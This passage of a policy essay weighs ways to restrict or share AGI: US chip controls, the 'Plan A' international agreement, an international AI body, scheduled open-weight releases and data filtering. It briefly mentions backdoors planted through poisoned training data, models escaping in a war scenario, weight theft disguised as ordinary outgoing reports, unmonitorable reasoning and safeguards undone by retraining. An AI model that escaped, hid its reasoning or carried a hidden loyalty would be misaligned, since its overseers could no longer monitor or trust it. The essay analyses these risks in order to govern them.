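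By December the American government had still not restricted open weights. CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that officials were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not punished any Chinese developer for distillation. On November 24 a White House official restated the administration's "strong support" for open-weight models (The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). Of Anthropic's three measures, the government has moved furthest on chips.

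### What the chip controls have delayed

Chinese developers had been getting around earlier chip controls by renting American chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for some overseas data centres that supply Chinese developers with large amounts of advanced computing. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already supply this computing must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue.

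Early signs suggest that the pressure works. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, that better defences against distillation delayed Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which was planned for November, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027.

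Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation slow the later stage of training, in which developers refine a model, so their first effect is to delay updates. Limits on computing affect the first and largest stage, which developers must complete to build a new flagship model.

Developers can partly adapt. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. Z.ai and DeepSeek are also working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether these chips can sustain long training runs.

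These controls target a great power's companies, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would track chips mainly to keep them from terrorists. The two aims overlap because Chinese developers publish many of the best open models, so a delay to Kimi K4 also delays everyone who would have downloaded it. But Kimi K3 is as available as it was in July, because developers have no control over weights they have already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out this limit and argues that controls work only at the right chokepoints.

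### Whether a clampdown could lead to war

Restricting access to AGI might itself endanger peace. In Barak's "hot mess" scenario, people blame AI for job losses, opposition slows the building of data centres, and companies reserve scarce compute for their richest customers. Then a terrorist attack panics the US government into a clampdown, after which only AI companies and the security services use the best models. Rumours spread about what those models can do, and a few of the models escape and seem to confirm the rumours. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret effort of its own, until one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

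Stopping AGI from spreading depends on many steps, and events in 2026 support some more than others. The June order on Fable showed that the US government can withdraw a model within hours, but the government reversed the order in less than three weeks. China responded by releasing more open models. In September and October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms, using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Washington didn't ban open models afterwards, though it might react differently to an attack on American banks or one that killed people.

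Secrecy could also come without a clampdown. American companies already keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, and Beijing may restrict its best models for commercial reasons. A clampdown would add to that danger.

Secrecy is the most dangerous part of Barak's story because each side has to guess how likely the other is to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if its rival gains one, and 30 in a war that would prevent this. It is better off striking if it thinks the chance is above 30%. It would hold back if inspectors could show that the rival's project had only a 10% chance of succeeding, but it would attack if the project were secret and rumours raised its estimate to 40%.

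Hendrycks and colleagues start from a similar situation but are more hopeful, because they expect the threat of sabotage to stop either side from trying for dominance. This deterrence also depends on each side knowing what the other is doing, so they recommend inspections, clear warnings about which acts would bring which response, and ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. A government could therefore keep weights closed and still lower the risk of war by letting rivals see what its systems can do, but a clampdown that hid those abilities would weaken deterrence.

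Chip controls could also make China more willing to invade Taiwan. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect an invasion to damage Western AI much more than China's. Limiting what China can buy from Taiwan's factories also reduces what it would lose if a war destroyed them. This is probably a small part of any decision to invade, but it counts against the controls.

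The two governments have taken first steps to reduce the guessing. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, they agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

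Neither agreement limits development or lets inspectors into a data centre. Trump said in September that America would not be "putting on brakes" and would not open up its AI to China, because America was at least a year ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Most measurements put China's open models less than a year behind. A president who overestimates the lead may see little need for an agreement, and may overreact when the next Chinese model is better than expected.

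### What a few months are worth

Even a short delay can prevent a lot of harm if defenders use the time. Suppose a dangerous capability will become widely available in six months, defences will take 18 months to build, and each month in which the capability is available without them carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The world would be exposed for 12 months, at a total risk of about 11%. Delaying the capability by six months would halve the exposure and cut the risk to about 6%. Delaying it by a year would eliminate the exposure. If nobody built the defences, the same delays would only postpone the danger.

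The strongest reply to people who dismiss controls because they can't last is that temporary controls can buy time to prepare. Toner and Barak both support buying time for this purpose, but Barak doubts that a pause automatically leads to useful preparation. Governments reacted to Covid-19 within weeks and to climate change over decades, and their response to AI may be more like their response to climate change until something goes badly wrong.

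A six-month delay, for example, would give maintainers of open-source software time to fix about 600 more of the flaws Anthropic has reported through Project Glasswing, out of a backlog of nearly 4,500, if they kept to their recent pace of about 100 a month. Paying for enough maintainers to double that pace would raise the number to 1,200, as many as a year's delay would allow without the extra help.

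## Plans that let many use AGI while few hold the models

Controls that gain time do more harm if they also keep hospitals, schools and small firms from using AGI. They can avoid this, because a billion people could send requests to a hosted AGI while only a few organisations held its weights.

### What hosting preserves and what users give up

A company that hosts a model keeps the power to monitor its use, cut people off, and repair or withdraw the model. But the company can catch misuse only if it, or its software, reads what people send. This is a minor concern when people ask for recipes, but a serious one once politicians plan their campaigns with AGI and journalists use it to investigate the government.

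Users also depend on the host. A hospital might have accounts with three hosts, each of which has a 10% chance of cutting it off in a given year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1% if they decide independently, but may be close to 10% if they all obey the same government. Having hosts in several countries therefore protects users better than having several hosts in one country.

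A hospital that downloads a model's weights controls the service but still doesn't know everything the model will do. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on "backdoors", which make a model misbehave in response to a certain trigger. As few as 250 poisoned training documents can create a backdoor, which isn't easy to find even with the weights.

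Broad use also lets people distill the models, so the few who hold them have to accept some distillation or detect it well enough to keep the copies far behind the originals.

### The agreement in Plan A

The most detailed plan of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that runs year by year to 2040. Its creators call it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040.

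Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor, explains the agreement behind the delay. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few factories make them. They would trace existing chips through power use and sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The planners estimate that these steps would account for 98.5% of the chips. Each government could then be fairly sure that the other wasn't secretly training a dangerous model, even if it expected the other to cheat. The planners calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive.

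The governments also set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it together. Private companies still train the models, and people worldwide can use them. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the greatest human experts. Researchers then have years to use these systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Other countries that accept the rules get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

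Even with this slowdown, AI would transform the economy. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, say that output would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Plan A therefore includes a citizen's dividend tied to the amount of computing. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These sums depend on growth far beyond anything on record. But Plan A would at least give people an income as well as access to AI.

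### Locked weights and public algorithms

Plan A separates inference data centres, which run approved models for customers, from research data centres, which train new models and run experiments. Anyone may send requests to an inference data centre, but it may release only checked answers. Research data centres are much more dangerous because someone could use them to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors.

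Inside a research data centre, one database holds the weights and some of the training data, which no human can view directly, not even the company's own researchers. A second holds the code, the experiments and the models' written reasoning. Members of the public can request anything in the second database, and anything that leaves the building also goes into a public record. They can also buy computing time in the data centre and run experiments on a half-trained model. In practice, almost every algorithm becomes public at once, while the weights stay secured.

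To protect the weights, the planners cap outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, but with the cap alone, a file the size of Kimi K3, about 2.8 terabytes, would get out in 32 days. However, everyone can see what leaves, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary reports. If the weights could make up only 1% of the outgoing data, the theft would take almost nine years. Models in the 2030s will probably be larger, so stealing them would take even longer.

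The rules for users depend on what they want the AI to do:

| Use | Where the AI runs | What the operator records |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Research data centres, under the strictest controls | Nearly everything, much of it open to the public |
| Making robots or chips, or research that could help someone engineer a pandemic | Inference data centres | Everything the AI does |
| Everything else, such as chatbots, legal work and most medicine | Inference data centres | Possibly nothing, if the model is behind the frontier |

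Even in the last group, the models refuse some requests and automatic filters check for misuse. The planners consider public use of frontier models essential. They think people learn much more about an AI system by using it than by reading a company's description of it.

### How much would leak

Locking up the weights doesn't stop ideas from spreading, and a secret project could use them. The planners compare three ways to run the research. Under full transparency, nearly all of it is public. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure site with American and Chinese auditors, who release edited reports, but the researchers go home at night knowing the unreleased ideas. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay on site and may not communicate with anyone outside.

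The planners, who say they aren't security experts, guess very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. Not all progress would leak even under full transparency, because some of it consists of huge collections of training data, which are harder to pass on than an idea.

The effect of a leak also depends on how much progress there is to leak. In the table, the percentages are assumed to apply to progress counted in factors of ten, so half of a hundredfold gain is a tenfold gain.

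| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Secret project's gain if lawful research makes algorithms 100 times as efficient | Gain if lawful research makes them 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | 67% | 22-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 8.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |

The planners' main answer to leaks is that a secret project gains less from slow research that is fully public than from fast research that is only partly public. Regulators would slow the development of new algorithms and let AI improve mostly through more computing power, which nobody can copy from a public database.

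### Why the planners still prefer openness

The planners fear bad regulation more than secret projects. They estimate about a 10% chance that a secret project will develop, undetected, AI better than top human experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the whole agreement will collapse or badly weaken by then. If governments have to decide which experiments are too dangerous, they will need good advice, but most people with the relevant facts now work for the companies those governments would regulate.

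An evaluator at METR describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence how little outsiders can now see inside AI companies. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance. It couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers checked the answers, and for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss all of them. Under full transparency, a scientist who noticed something odd could look further and ask colleagues about it.

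Openness would also weaken the race between companies, since rivals could read any discovery immediately. The planners give the example of models that reason in a form people can't read, which might perform better but would be harder to monitor. A company would have little reason to take that risk for an advantage it had to share at once. Published training records would also make it much harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model.

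The planners admit that companies might avoid safety research whose results could embarrass them, and that the leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan. The METR evaluator supports full transparency but concedes that it would wipe out enormously valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. The evaluator expects the world will probably have to settle for outside audits.

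### Objections to Plan A

Publishing algorithms could make the open-weight models already in circulation more dangerous. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader worries that people could apply newly published techniques to weights they downloaded years earlier. Plan A would ban new advanced open-weight models, but it couldn't recall old ones. The same reader thinks companies would still want to be first with a discovery. Another reader reports that one of the planners has since accepted much of this point and now expects regulation to account for most of the slowdown in research.

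A third reader doubts that regulators could manage it. The reader imagines an American agency with 200 staff. Academics tell the agency that an Indian model seems to have become smarter, while others complain about a biased European model and a data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency starts talks with India, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The reader doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and would rather restrict chips, which inspectors can count. This seems right to me for agencies in general, though AI assistants might help this one keep up.

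Plan A also gives little detail on how governments would settle disputes. In one scene from 2031, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should replace threats with a procedure. One of the planners replied that they would gladly adopt a better structure if somebody proposed one, and that even this loose arrangement is better than none.

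The threats would be serious, because each country could destroy the other's data centres. Under Plan A, the United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other country keeps sending them permission to run. If one side cheats, the other can destroy the cheater's computing power, but expects to lose its own in return.

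Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that a government would carry this out. If the United States cheated, China could either attack and lose its own data centres, or keep them and race. If it attacked, China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could soon rebuild what it had destroyed, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. A president who hesitated for a few days might be too late.

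Delay would be very dangerous because the world would keep building chips during the pause. Forethought expects about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Anyone who cheated could also use every algorithm that regulators had banned, since all of them would be public.

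Forethought would therefore start by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could still build more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy chips that were already earning a lot of money. But this approach would work poorly with full transparency, because two thirds of the progress it relies on would leak to secret projects. A government that freezes chips would probably need to keep more research secret.

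### Who could read the requests

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also warns that Plan A would let governments read nearly everything people do with AI. The plan limits guaranteed private use to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. It allows up to 100 million for partially private use and 100 billion for use with no privacy. If all three limits were reached, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy.

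In the discussion below the essay, its writer compares private AI with strong encryption. Most people never deliberately choose encryption, but everyone is safer if enough people use it, because using it then doesn't look suspicious and others can switch to it when they need to. Open weights already make private AI possible, since a medium-sized company can run a model on its own servers. A planner answered that Plan A would still work if it dropped its ban on open weights and allowed much more private use. This is a large concession, because the ban is also the plan's main protection against someone using a downloaded model to engineer a pandemic. The planner accepted that terrorists would probably do this eventually, but hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes.

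Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, objects more broadly that the system for checking whether countries obey the agreement could also be used for repression, with few safeguards against this. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the American government can already look into data centres, and that the president can take over a company whenever he likes. Plan A would let the public and other countries see what the American government sees.

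This reply works for the training of models, which would become far more public than it is now, but less well for users' conversations. Today an American agency generally has to demand records from a company and give a reason, but under Plan A it would have equipment on the network. Users would be better protected if companies in several countries ran the models and let foreign auditors check that nobody kept private conversations.

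### One international body

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal, would go further and put most frontier computing under a single international organisation. That body would coordinate the development of advanced AI at one or a few secure sites. Member states would use the resulting models for approved purposes and share the technologies they produced. Quotas could later divide computing power by population and need instead of by who led in developing AI.

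The proposal's early structure comes from the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and German heavy industry under a common authority after the Second World War. Its argument against looser treaties is that they would fail because states cheat. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then ran a secret weapons programme with about 40,000 people. Western intelligence services learned its true size only from defectors. A few large sites would be easier to watch than hundreds, although the Soviet example suggests that members might hide some chips elsewhere.

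The international body could punish a country by withdrawing the best models, then all advanced models, and finally computing power. To stop the body from becoming a tyrant, member states would have their own remote off-switches, which perhaps 30% of the states could trigger together. The sites would be far from cities, so that a powerful state could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people.

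A low threshold for shutting down the AI makes it hard to protect a dangerous project, but it also makes sabotage easy. In a group of 20 countries, any six could shut down the AI that the other 14 used to run their hospitals. A higher threshold would prevent this, but a smaller bloc could then shield its own project by refusing to act. Users would also be worse off than under Plan A, because the body would monitor all contact between its AI systems and the outside world, and there would be no rival provider.

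Getting there would be risky too. Under the proposal, willing countries, perhaps led by France and Britain, would form a coalition and announce in advance what AI development elsewhere would lead them to intervene. According to the proposal, this would push others towards cooperation. But a country that didn't believe the threat might go ahead anyway, and the proposal itself warns that fear of a rival's AI could end in nuclear war.

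### Scheduled releases of open models

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would change much less. American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. The proposal would grant this protection on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed independent risk tests.

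Regularly releasing the weights of slightly older American models is meant to help compete with China, whose open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. American companies publish open models irregularly, so developers can't plan around them. With regular releases, many companies could host the same model and undercut one another on price. Many people would hold these older models, even though few would hold the newest. This would provide part of the wide diffusion that Drago and Laine want, though it wouldn't give anybody an income.

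The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the range of suitable models may be narrow. A model must be good enough to beat Chinese rivals and safe enough to publish, but not so good that it gives away a company's most valuable work. If Chinese open models trail the frontier by six months and defenders need nine months to prepare for a new hacking skill, an American company would have to release its model within six months to compete, at least three months before defenders are ready. A later date works only in fields where the best Chinese model is weak or the skill does little harm.

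A company that valued its secrets more than antitrust protection could decline the bargain and publish nothing, so the plan might bind only companies already willing to release models. A failed test would also have to delay the release, even if that broke the schedule, or commercial pressure would soon weaken the tests.

### Open models without the dangerous knowledge

A developer could widen this range by filtering dangerous material, such as documents on engineering viruses, out of a model's training data. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. In several 2025 studies, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, but it had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

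*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such filtering survives retraining. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was over ten times better than safeguards added after training. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

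The attack in the test also used fairly little computing power. By a rough calculation, one modern AI chip could process that much text with a model of that size in about nine hours. A state or a rich criminal group could do far more, and Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining can undo any safeguard. Once a single skilled person restores the knowledge and publishes the result, everybody else can download it. Filtering can therefore delay misuse more reliably than it can prevent it permanently.

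Modular training is meant to let a developer release a model without its dangerous knowledge while keeping that knowledge for approved users. The developer trains the model so that, say, virology is stored in its own group of weights, then removes those weights from the public version. Vetted laboratories could use the complete model on the developer's servers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) reports a test of a version of this on a small model trained on Wikipedia. After the biology weights were removed, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after an older erasure method. In July 2026 Amodei, writing for Anthropic, called newer work on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio promising, but gave no figures for how well the removal withstands retraining.

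Neither method does much to prevent hacking, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes nearly the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. AGI would pose a harder problem, because a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work of skilled people could presumably learn virology from textbooks, as students do. Filtering might slow it down, but less so as models got better at learning.

### How the designs compare

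The table compares each design with today's mix of closed and open models. The ratings are judgements that assume the design works as intended. The last row gives the condition most likely to determine whether the design works.

| | Plan A | MSADS | Scheduled open releases | Filtered or modular open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Better: hosts screen requests, and nobody can download new frontier models | Much better: monitors cover nearly all advanced AI use | Slightly worse: tests catch some dangers, but nobody can recall a release | Slightly better: biology is harder to misuse, hacking hardly at all |
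| **Racing** | Much better: shared limits and public algorithms leave little to win | Much better: one body coordinates frontier development | Little change: companies cooperate on security but still compete for the lead | Little change: filtering doesn't affect who is ahead |
| **Loss of control** | Better: researchers get ten more years, though a breakdown would be faster and more dangerous | Better: there are few sites to guard, though one flaw could affect them all | Slightly worse: more people retrain capable models, though more can also study them | Little change: filtering removes knowledge, not bad tendencies |
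| **Concentration of power** | Mixed: more companies reach the frontier, but governments can see most AI use | Mixed: states can check the central body, but users have no other provider | Better: organisations can run good models without a host's permission | Better: the same holds, though developers keep the full versions |
| **Sharing of wealth** | Much better: citizens get a dividend, and other countries get a share | Better: poorer countries get computing power, though their citizens may not get income | Slightly better: competition lowers prices but pays nobody an income | Slightly better: AI gets cheaper, but ownership stays the same |
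| **Depends most on** | Governments being willing to destroy a cheat's data centres and lose their own | Great powers giving up control of their chips | A release date that suits both defenders and customers | Nobody restoring the missing knowledge and publishing the result |
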